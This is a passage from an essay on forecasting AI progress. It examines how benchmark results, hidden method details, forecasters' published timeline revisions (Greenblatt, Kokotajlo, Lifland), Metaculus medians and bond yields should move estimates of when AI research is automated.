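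The Hierarchical Reasoning Model of 2025 is a clearer case because outsiders could examine how it worked. Guan Wang and colleagues at Sapient Intelligence, a Singapore start-up, built a model with only 27 million parameters and trained it on about 1,000 examples. They reported a score of 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. This beat some far larger language models. They attributed the result to a brain-inspired design in which one part of the network plans slowly while another does rapid, detailed computation.

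ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, examined the model in *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025). The model scored 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, lower than the reported figure but still remarkable for its size. The researchers then replaced its two-part design with an ordinary transformer of similar size and changed little else. The transformer came within about five percentage points of the original model's score.

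Much more of the score came from a loop that the original paper hardly discussed, in which the model repeatedly improves its last answer. Adding one round of this refinement raised the score by 13 points. The model had also trained on the worked examples that accompany each test puzzle. When the researchers trained it on those examples alone, it still scored 31 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the full version. So most of its ability came from practising on the particular puzzles it would face, which is permitted but has little in common with general reasoning.

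Someone who had shortened her timeline because a brain-like design seemed to be a missing piece should have reversed most of that change, though she could still be interested in the refinement loop. That October, Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau of Samsung published the Tiny Recursive Model, which kept the repeated refinement but replaced the two parts with one smaller network. It reached about 45 per cent with 7 million parameters.

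A score can also depend partly on the test conditions. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize published two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. The model scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It scored 99.9 per cent with a second harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

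A forecaster following a trend should compare Astra's 62.7 per cent on the standard harness with older models' scores on the same harness. Using 99.9 per cent instead would credit the model with up to 37 points that came from different software. The higher score is a better guide to what customers could do if they get the same features, and it suggests that software outside the model can make up for some weaknesses in memory. OpenAI said that Astra had saturated the test, but ARC Prize said that it was not calling the model AGI.

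### Gains that shrink in larger models

Researchers usually test new methods on small models because large training runs cost too much. Those tests can be badly misleading. Optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into changes in its weights, are one example. Researchers have repeatedly claimed that a replacement for AdamW, the optimiser most developers have long used, would train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

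In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford compared the optimiser AdamW with ten alternatives. To make the comparison fair, they tuned the settings of all eleven separately, and they trained models of four sizes on different amounts of data. The best alternatives trained models with 100 million parameters about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW did, but models with 1.2 billion only 1.1 times as fast.

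At the growth rates Ho and colleagues measured up to 2023, effective compute doubled every three and a half months. A method that really doubled training speed would therefore equal three and a half months of progress. A 1.4-fold gain would equal about seven weeks, and a 1.1-fold gain about two weeks.

Earlier researchers had often tuned their new optimiser carefully and compared it with AdamW on poor settings, so part of the speedup they claimed came from the tuning rather than the optimiser. For one small model, Wen and colleagues found that changing only AdamW's learning rate could make a commonly used recipe up to twice as fast, which matches the biggest gains claimed for its rivals. They also found that one optimiser could be ahead halfway through training and behind at the end.

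In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021), Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google rebuilt many published changes to the transformer in the same code and found that most made no meaningful difference. Those that did help were mostly small changes or ones originally developed in that code. The researchers generally did not retune the settings for each change, so they may have rejected a few good ideas. But a method that works only after extensive retuning is less likely to spread quickly.

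Even the 1.1-fold result is not final, because Wen and colleagues' largest model was tiny by commercial standards. Researchers at the Chinese company Moonshot AI estimated in 2025 that Muon, one of the optimisers in the Stanford study, needed about half as much compute as AdamW. The company then used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. A company is unlikely to risk an expensive training run on an optimiser it distrusts, so this is some evidence that Muon helps at scale, though it doesn't show how much.

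Some gains grow with model size. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM did, so a forecaster who discounted every small-model result would have underestimated one of the most important designs of the past decade.

### The olympiad result and software engineering

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives secondary-school students six problems in two sessions of four and a half hours. On 19 July 2025, Alexander Wei of OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had solved five of that year's problems under the same time limits, without tools or internet access. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former medallists graded each proof independently and agreed on 35 points out of 42, the threshold for a gold medal. Only 67 of the 630 human contestants reached that score.

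The olympiad had not officially graded OpenAI's answers. Two days later, Google DeepMind announced that an advanced version of Gemini had also scored 35. The olympiad's own coordinators had marked Gemini's answers. The organisers cautioned that they could not check how much computing power any company had used, or whether people had helped its model. OpenAI published its proofs, so other mathematicians could at least confirm the answers.

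In 2021, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an AI an 8 per cent chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it at least 16 per cent. They were arguing about whether AI would progress smoothly, as Christiano expected, or in more sudden jumps.

If we take Christiano's forecast as 8 per cent and Yudkowsky's as 16 per cent, the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's view. Someone who had thought the two equally likely to be right should therefore have raised Yudkowsky's chance to about 67 per cent. If no AI had won gold by 2025, she should have raised Christiano's to only about 52 per cent. Christiano had also given a 4 per cent chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, which he usually took to be the sixth. Neither company's model solved the sixth problem in 2025.

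The result surprised even people who followed the field closely. A few days earlier, the testing project MathArena had given the same problems to publicly available models, and the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, earned only about 13 points. But soon afterwards two researchers, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, got Gemini 2.5 Pro to solve five of the six problems by having it repeatedly check and revise its proofs. They did this after the problems had become public and without official marking, so their result isn't equivalent to the original. Still, it suggests that much of the gap came from how people used the models, and that an entirely new training method wasn't necessary.

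OpenAI's researchers said they had used general methods that worked even where solutions were hard to check. Forecasters then had to decide whether these methods would help AI do long software projects. Ryan Greenblatt at first expected them to help only a little. An AI can run tests on its own code, so he didn't think checking was the main obstacle in software engineering, and better performance on hard-to-check proofs would not obviously remove the main obstacle, whatever it was.

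A reader replied that tasks with poor feedback were the most likely to delay the automation of AI research, because AI would improve faster where feedback was good. Weakness on such tasks might also explain why models did better on tests than in people's daily work. Greenblatt said the reader was probably right and mostly retracted his comment.

Greenblatt revised only part of his view. He still thought that AI could become very good at software engineering without much progress on hard-to-check tasks, and he expected no noticeable jump when the olympiad methods reached commercial models. Another reader suggested that the model must have become better at handling long contexts, since contestants get an average of an hour and a half per problem. Greenblatt doubted this and guessed that the model had combined many separate attempts, each with at most about 100,000 tokens of sequential reasoning.

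The first evidence after the announcement suggested that the method could work in at least one other kind of contest. In August 2025, OpenAI used the same olympiad model, without retraining it, as part of a system that reached gold level at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Only five of the 330 human contestants scored higher. But contest programs are short and self-contained, and a computer can test them immediately, so the result did not show whether the method would help with long projects.

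GPT-5 came out that month without the olympiad method. On METR's tests it had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, somewhat below the 2 hours 45 minutes that Greenblatt had predicted. OpenAI has not said enough for outsiders to know when a later model first used the method, but no obvious jump followed in METR's time horizons or Epoch AI's index. Greenblatt's prediction therefore held. The method may still have helped keep the trend going, but these measures can't show whether it did.

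AI's progress in mathematics was much more dramatic, as the results of 2026 show. But Lean has made many proofs easy to check, so those results are weaker evidence of how AI does at work where nothing checks the answer. Explaining a proof to other people is closer to that kind of work, and the models did it poorly. Roland Bauerschmidt, a mathematician at New York University, called some of the 722 manuscripts AI slop, according to Infobae, and Buckmaster told NPR that the Navier–Stokes paper was terribly written. The reader who challenged Greenblatt may have been right about which tasks matter most, but solving famous problems is poor evidence that AI has mastered those tasks.

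### Advances visible only in results

Forecasters who distrust announcements may wrongly ignore a real advance because nobody has explained it. OpenAI has not named the model that wrote the 722 manuscripts or published its prompts. The Pioneer reports that the Navier–Stokes model had been in training only since late August and was, according to OpenAI, significantly better at mathematics than GPT-6 Astra. Outsiders can see some of what the model achieved but can't tell whether the cause was a new idea, more computing power or better training data.

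OpenAI kept the training method for its reasoning model o1 secret, and outsiders had no detailed description of how to train a comparable model until DeepSeek published one in January 2025. A forecaster who refused to update until she could read about the method would have ignored four months of public results.

When a claim is likely to hold, waiting for it to pass every check can produce a larger error than believing it outright. In the example at the start of this section, if the claim has a 40 per cent chance of holding, a forecaster who stays at 30 per cent is about seven points too low, while one who believes the claim outright is about 13 points too high. If the chance is 80 per cent, the forecast should be 45.8 per cent, so waiting leaves it about 16 points too low and believing the claim outright makes it only about four points too high.

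Without a description of the method, she can still look at how widely performance has improved. Special training could explain a higher score on one test, but that is less likely if the same model also improves at unrelated tasks its developers had not prepared it for. The informatics result was useful because OpenAI had entered its mathematics model unchanged. The 722 manuscripts cover many branches of mathematics, which makes a single trick unlikely, but she can learn little from them about whether the model can manage a software project or learn a new job.

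Secrecy also affects how she should interpret a year without announcements. Take the earlier forecaster who gave a breakthrough a 30 per cent chance this year, and whose forecast of 38.5 per cent would rise to 70 if it came and fall to 25 if it did not. A quiet year should take her all the way down to 25 only if she would certainly hear about a breakthrough. Suppose instead that companies would keep it secret until the following year in four cases out of ten. After a quiet year, there is still a chance that it has happened:

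(0.3 × 0.4) ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7) ≈ 15%

Her forecast should then fall only to about 32 per cent. If the company reveals the breakthrough in January, she should raise it to 70 per cent.

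## How forecasters have moved after real announcements

Few forecasters have published enough numbers for anyone to check whether their reactions follow the rules of probability. Ryan Greenblatt is the best-documented exception. He wrote down what he expected from GPT-5 before it came out, what he believed afterwards, and how he would respond to several ways 2026 might go.

### Greenblatt and GPT-5

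When OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, Greenblatt saw reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025. Companies were still spending little on reinforcement learning and could quickly spend more. OpenAI might not yet have tried hard to apply it to long programming tasks. Larger initial training runs had disappointed, but perhaps only through bad luck. By July 2025 he had lost some confidence in this view. Anthropic's new models were weaker than he would have expected if it were right, and OpenAI had released nothing much better than o3 at software engineering.

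GPT-5 was due within weeks, so Greenblatt used it as a test. o3 had a time horizon of 1.5 hours and had come out about four months earlier. Horizons had recently doubled every four months, so the trend implied 3 hours for GPT-5. Greenblatt thought GPT-5 was more likely to fall below the trend than above it, and chose a median of 2.75 hours. A horizon of more than 6 hours, two doublings beyond o3, would mean that progress in 2025 had been fast and would probably stay fast. A result below the trend would be strong evidence against such fast progress, but he warned that it would be harder to recognise because tests can't easily distinguish a 2-hour horizon from a 3-hour one.

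METR measured a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, a quarter of a doubling short of Greenblatt's median, or about one month of progress. One reader pointed out that the figure rose to 2 hours 41 minutes if METR left out spurious failures, which nearly closed the gap. On its own, this result should hardly have changed Greenblatt's forecast.

His forecast changed by much more than that. At the start of 2025 he gave full automation of AI research a 25 per cent chance by the start of 2029 and a 50 per cent chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5, he wrote for Redwood Research that the figures were now about 15 and 45 per cent. The drop from 25 to 15 per cent took his odds from 1:3 to 3:17, as if he had seen evidence about half as likely if automation arrives by the start of 2029 as if it doesn't.

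Most of that evidence was that no large jump had happened all year. He lengthened his timeline even though progress had sped up, with time horizons doubling about every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024. He had thought it quite plausible that horizons would already have reached 8 hours, so when they didn't, he had to move his forecast later by conservation of expected evidence.

He also estimated that automation by 2029 would now probably require AI to complete month-long tasks 80 per cent of the time by the start of 2028. The length of the tasks it could complete would have to double every 96 days, and he gave that a 25 per cent chance. Even if that happened, he expected automating research engineering to take well over a year, and automating the rest of the research to take another three to 18 months.

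The later date moved less because steady progress also made Greenblatt more confident that the trend would continue and less worried that AI would level off soon after GPT-4. He removed ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and added five of them to the four years that followed.

### The charge of over-updating

A reader of the post asked why this was not an overreaction to a single model. The reader suggested that OpenAI might have wanted GPT-5 to match its rivals as cheaply as possible, to put pressure on Anthropic's prices, or to avoid alarming the public, while it kept developing stronger models. The reader also doubted that the usual tests captured much of real software engineering.

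In his post, Greenblatt compares his views with those he held in January, and his main evidence is a year of results from several companies. Even if GPT-5 had scored exactly 2.75 hours, the large jump would still not have occurred.

The charge is stronger against one of Greenblatt's smaller inferences. He understood that GPT-5 probably wasn't built on a much better initial training run, and took this as some evidence that OpenAI expected little from larger runs. If OpenAI had simply wanted a cheap model, its choice would be weaker evidence of what larger runs could achieve. By early 2026 he expected companies to greatly increase the compute they used for training, probably mostly in the initial stage, and expected large returns from it.

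### The reversal in 2026

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) explains why Greenblatt then moved the other way, raising his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15 per cent to a little under 30. A footnote puts the new figure at perhaps 26 per cent and gives 30 per cent for a slightly easier milestone, at which a company would rather fire everyone working on AI research than go back to the AI of 2020.

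The new evidence had doubled his odds, bringing his probability to 26 per cent. This almost exactly cancelled the effect of the evidence from 2025 and returned him to his forecast of 14 months before, although there were now 14 fewer months in which automation could arrive.

Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex 5.2 both performed well above Greenblatt's expectations, but he wrote that this "isn't that much of an update by itself", since some models are bound to be larger jumps than others. Then Opus 4.6 beat his expectations again, even after he had raised them, and OpenAI's next models probably did too. Several surprises in the same direction are much harder to explain as ordinary variation.

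He had also seen AI complete programming projects that would take a person months or years. Claude had written a C compiler almost by itself. Greenblatt built software to coordinate several AI agents and gave them two very large projects, on which they did what looked like three to twelve months of useful work. The code was poor, and he had to remind the agents of their priorities and tell them to keep going.

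In all of these projects, the agents could easily check their own work. They could write tests, run them and keep fixing whatever failed, so a bad decision rarely ruined the project. Greenblatt had expected time horizons on such tasks to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. He now thought they were about 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100 times. He called this a key place where he had been wrong.

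He also saw some reasons for caution in the same period. AI still had poor judgement in many fields, and its judgement was improving much more slowly than its general ability to work alone. On a difficult AI research problem, his agents made only as much progress as a strong professional would make in a few days to a little over a week, largely because they were bad at finding ideas and choosing between them. Little of the work at AI companies is as easy to check as a compiler. He admitted that his numbers were unstable, and that another week of thought had just moved them moderately later.

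### What he had said he would do

A few months earlier, Greenblatt had described in his Redwood Research post on Anthropic's forecast how he would respond to different outcomes in 2026.

| What happens in 2026 | How he said he would respond |
|---|---|
| By December, AI speeds up engineers by about 1.75 times and typically does tasks of nearly a day | Slightly later dates, and a clearly lower chance of full automation before 2029 |
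| Progress is somewhat faster than that | Earlier dates, with no figures given |
| By June, AI speeds up engineers about threefold and usually does tasks of several weeks | About a 20 per cent chance of full automation before May 2027, and a median of about mid-2029 |
| Progress is much slower than expected | Later dates, and a higher chance that powerful AI is not coming soon |

Events matched the second row. He had extended METR's trend and expected time horizons to reach 16 hours at the end of 2026, but Claude Mythos Preview had reached that level by May. The June condition, however, apparently wasn't met. In its August update, AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo estimated the speed-up for programmers at 2x, and that Greenblatt's private estimate for research labour as a whole was 1.7x.

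So he moved in the direction he had promised. The second row has no figures, so nobody can check the size of the move properly, but the third row allows a rough comparison. His 2025 median must have been slightly after the start of 2033, and in early 2026 he gave early 2031 for the slightly easier milestone. That shift is about half the distance to mid-2029, where much more extreme news would have taken him.

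The tasks that surprised him help explain why he responded so strongly to progress that was only somewhat faster than expected. In the timetable he had drawn up for Anthropic's forecast, which he had thought very unlikely to be met, AI would usually complete huge, easily checked projects from scratch by October or November 2026. Claude's C compiler came early that year. It was an easier project than his example, a rebuilt Rust compiler that ran as fast as the original, but it suggested that AI was keeping up with the timetable on this kind of work. His table of responses did not cover progress that was extreme on some tasks and moderate on others.

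### Kokotajlo and Lifland

Daniel Kokotajlo used to put the chance of AGI at 10 per cent or more for each of 2024, 2025 and 2026. He explained in July 2025 that when he made those estimates, forecasters had no trends to extend and had "some scary big jumps like o3 to digest". Once there was a trend, it pointed to later dates.

*Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) lists the median forecasts for AGI that Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have given since 2018. The table shows the most recent ones. Its last row applies the shift of about a year and a half that AI Futures Project announced in April 2026.

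| Date | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Between the first two rows, work on the same model led Kokotajlo to move his forecast a year later and Lifland to move his a year earlier. Lifland and a colleague had been building the model, which started from AI test scores and added time for the gaps between those tests and real work. Kokotajlo found the argument about gaps convincing, though he suspected that the slowdown in initial training had prepared him to accept it. Lifland changed his forecast because the model gave earlier dates than he had expected. Neither was responding to an announcement, and their forecasts ended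 up closer together.

The later shift to longer forecasts also had little to do with any one release. Kokotajlo moved to the end of 2029 after a conversation with Greenblatt, whose reasoning he broadly accepted, so treating their two changes as separate evidence would count some of Greenblatt's arguments twice. Lifland moved from 2031 to 2033 after correcting errors in his model and learning that AI tools could slow programmers down. He moved to 2035 when a new, unfinished model gave later dates. Most of his four-year change came from better calculations, which he could in principle have done before 2025 began.

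Several newspapers made the change look larger by comparing 2027, the year AI 2027 gave as most likely, with results from the new model or with Kokotajlo's new median. His median moved by about two and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026, but measuring from 2027 makes the change nearly four years.

In April 2026 both men shortened their forecasts. Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. AI Futures Project lists four main causes:

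- METR had introduced its new set of tasks.
- The forecasters added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo was so impressed by Opus 4.6 that he reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80 per cent reliability, from three years to one.

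We can roughly estimate how much each change contributed to Kokotajlo's new date. In a reply to a reader on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland calculated that raising Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 would move his date from June to October 2028. If the effect is proportional, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 brought the date forward by about a year. Reducing the required horizon from three years to one removes 1.6 doublings, which brings it forward by another six months. Together these account for the whole shift of about 18 months. About two-thirds of the shift therefore came from accumulated data, including METR's new measurements of old models, and the other third came from one striking model.

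That last third is also the least certain. Nobody has observed the horizon at which a company could do without programmers, so Kokotajlo was revising a guess. Lifland assumed the required horizon was much longer, and putting his figure into Kokotajlo's forecast delays the automated coder by a further 14 months. This one judgement can move the date by almost as much as all the evidence of early 2026 did.

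The group also gave some weight to news other than test results. By early February, nine months after its release, Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year. Some researchers at AI companies still expected their own work to be automated sooner than Kokotajlo and Lifland predicted. The group argued that this was some evidence for earlier automation, because if nobody at the companies had expected an automated coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt that one would arrive by then.

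The August update barely changed Kokotajlo's dates, but it made him slightly more confident. His forecasts from time horizons, company revenue and the speed-up of programmers all gave nearly the same date for the automated coder, and he narrowed his distribution. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he had chosen the inputs for all three. The forecasters tried not to look at the results while choosing, but AI Futures Project concedes that they might have been subconsciously biased towards what they already believed. The larger change came in November, after METR published its estimate of the pace of progress at Anthropic, a single publication that drew on accumulated evidence.

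### Testing Greenblatt's record

Greenblatt's figures for the end of 2028 form a short series, 25, 15 and 26 per cent, which we can put through Augenblick and Rabin's test. His two changes were 10 and 11 points, so their squares add up to

0.10² + 0.11² = 0.0221

For someone who updates correctly, this should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. But his uncertainty rose slightly, from 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.1924. He moved 0.027 more than that change justified, the equivalent of nearly three ten-point moves.

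Greenblatt's forecasts don't show that he overreacted. A forecaster who correctly updated on one piece of evidence that halved her odds and another that doubled them would have almost the same record. For a forecast that starts at 30 per cent, the test's threshold is about 2.5, which is more than 100 times the total movement in Greenblatt's series.

We can tell from the three published figures that he changed direction, but not whether he should have. The figures also leave out any changes he made and reversed in between, such as those in the week before his 2026 post. If we used 30 per cent as the last figure, which would mix two milestones, his total movement would rise by almost half.

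### Crowds and moods

In the July 2026 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi compared the median forecast for the arrival of general AI on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, 15 days before and 15 days after major model releases. They studied 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released such models. The median moved earlier for 17 of the dates and later for 13.

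A fair coin tossed 30 times has a nearly 30% chance of landing heads at least 17 times, so a major release was barely more useful than a coin toss for predicting the direction of the crowd's next move. This is roughly what one would hope to see if forecasters already expected regular improvements. But the 30 cases are not independent. For example, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out two days apart, so their windows mostly cover the same month.

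The result also depends on which question forecasters are asked. Metaculus's definition includes robotic skills, which a better language model might not bring much closer. Andrews and Farboodi found signs that even the 13 disappointing releases were good news on average on other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel in April and May 2026, after the release of the models that had led Kokotajlo and Lifland to move their dates 18 months earlier. The median expert still chose 2050 as the year AGI would arrive, if it came at all. Because the survey was spread over two months, it can't show who changed their forecast after which release. It does show that a series of models can change the minds of people who follow AI full-time without bringing a broader group's forecasts close to theirs.

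Public mood has moved much more than any of these forecasts. Wiblin recalls that GPT-5 was "bang on the existing capabilities trend" but that the public saw it as a massive flop. He was finishing a video on why experts' timelines had lengthened when Opus 4.5 reversed the mood. Epoch AI's index showed progress continuing at its faster rate throughout.

Wiblin's response to Claude Mythos shows the value of waiting for one more result. On Anthropic's version of the index, Mythos Preview made about six months of progress in three. If that pace had lasted, a forecaster who expected AGI in eight years would have had to cut that to four. But progress returned to its old rate over the next two months. Wiblin thinks the most likely explanation is that Anthropic had trained an unusually large model from scratch, earlier than past trends suggested. In that case, Mythos brought AGI forward by about three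 months. He cautions that two results, two months apart, can't settle the question.

### Bond markets

Investors don't publish their timelines, but what they pay for long-term bonds depends on how they see the future. A bond's yield is the yearly return to someone who buys it at today's price. If people expect AI to make them much richer, they have less reason to save, so yields should rise. Yields should also rise if people think AI may kill them, because saving matters less if they may not live to spend the money. Greater uncertainty should lower yields, because people save more as a precaution.

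Andrews and Farboodi measured how yields on American government bonds changed around the same 30 releases. Because the periods around many releases overlapped, they used a regression to estimate the typical change on each day before and after a release. They compared the result with those from 5,000 sets of random dates, each with the same number of dates per year as the real releases. In another test, they kept the release dates and shifted the bond data by up to 199 trading days.

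Long-term yields fell, on average by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. The evidence that this was not chance is moderate. In a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, random dates would produce a result this large about 4 per cent of the time, after allowing for the many bonds tested, and the shifted data gave 8 per cent. In the researchers' preferred 30-day window, the figures were 13 and 15 per cent.

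No single announcement explains the result, because yields still fell when the researchers removed any one, two or three releases. An earlier version of the study, which covered only 2023 and 2024, also found that yields fell. Yields usually started to drop before the release. News may have leaked, since outside experts often test models in advance, but something unrelated to AI could also have caused the early drop.

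The drop was concentrated around the 17 releases after which Metaculus forecasts had moved to earlier dates. This suggests that investors were responding to news about AI progress, although simple theory predicts a rise when people come to expect AGI sooner. In the researchers' simplest model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by 0.098 points. If all 30 releases had the first effect and nothing offset it, investors would have cut their forecasts of annual growth by about 1.5 points, which is hard to believe.

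Other economists have proposed explanations in which good news about AI lowers yields without making investors gloomier about growth. The gains may go to people who own shares, leaving households that rely on safe bonds expecting less. Wealthy people may save most of what they gain and buy more bonds. Or AI may improve the American government's finances, making its debt safer. Björkegren found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) that yields fell after companies released closed models but rose after releases of open ones, whose weights anyone can download. The total effect of AI news may therefore be smaller than the first study suggests, and bond prices may partly reflect who will profit from AI as well as how soon it will arrive.

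The study is therefore some evidence that investors take large effects from AI seriously. But it can't be converted into a number of years, because several opposite beliefs about the future could explain the same fall in yields.

### Thresholds written in advance

A reader asked whether Greenblatt had over-updated on a single model. This would be hard to answer if he had not written down a prediction for GPT-5. The result was close to his median and far from the 6 hours that would have changed his mind, so most of the ten-point fall in his probability of automation by 2029 must have come from something else.

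People who keep no such record may not know why their forecasts moved. Lifland's median fell from 2060 in 2021 to 2035 by the middle of 2024. He could later name the test results that had surprised him in 2022, but he wrote that he had forgotten exactly why he moved to the medians he gave in January and the middle of 2024. He thought he made the second move at least partly because he had spent time with people who had shorter timelines. In January 2026 he invited readers of AI Futures Project's blog to predict that year's test scores, company revenues, speed-up from AI and public opinion.

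Predictions like these establish what would be surprising. To establish how much a surprise should change the forecast, a forecaster also has to write down the date or probability she would move to, as Greenblatt did for June 2026. He had stated a demanding condition, a threefold speed-up, so nobody could later present a speed-up of 1.7 or 2 as the event he had been waiting for.

His record was weakest on middling outcomes, which were the most likely. He could have added that if horizons reached 16 hours by June instead of December, he would raise his chance of full automation before 2029 to, say, 20 per cent. When he later gave 26 per cent, readers could then have attributed about six points to evidence he had not thought to list, mainly the huge projects that AI could check for itself.
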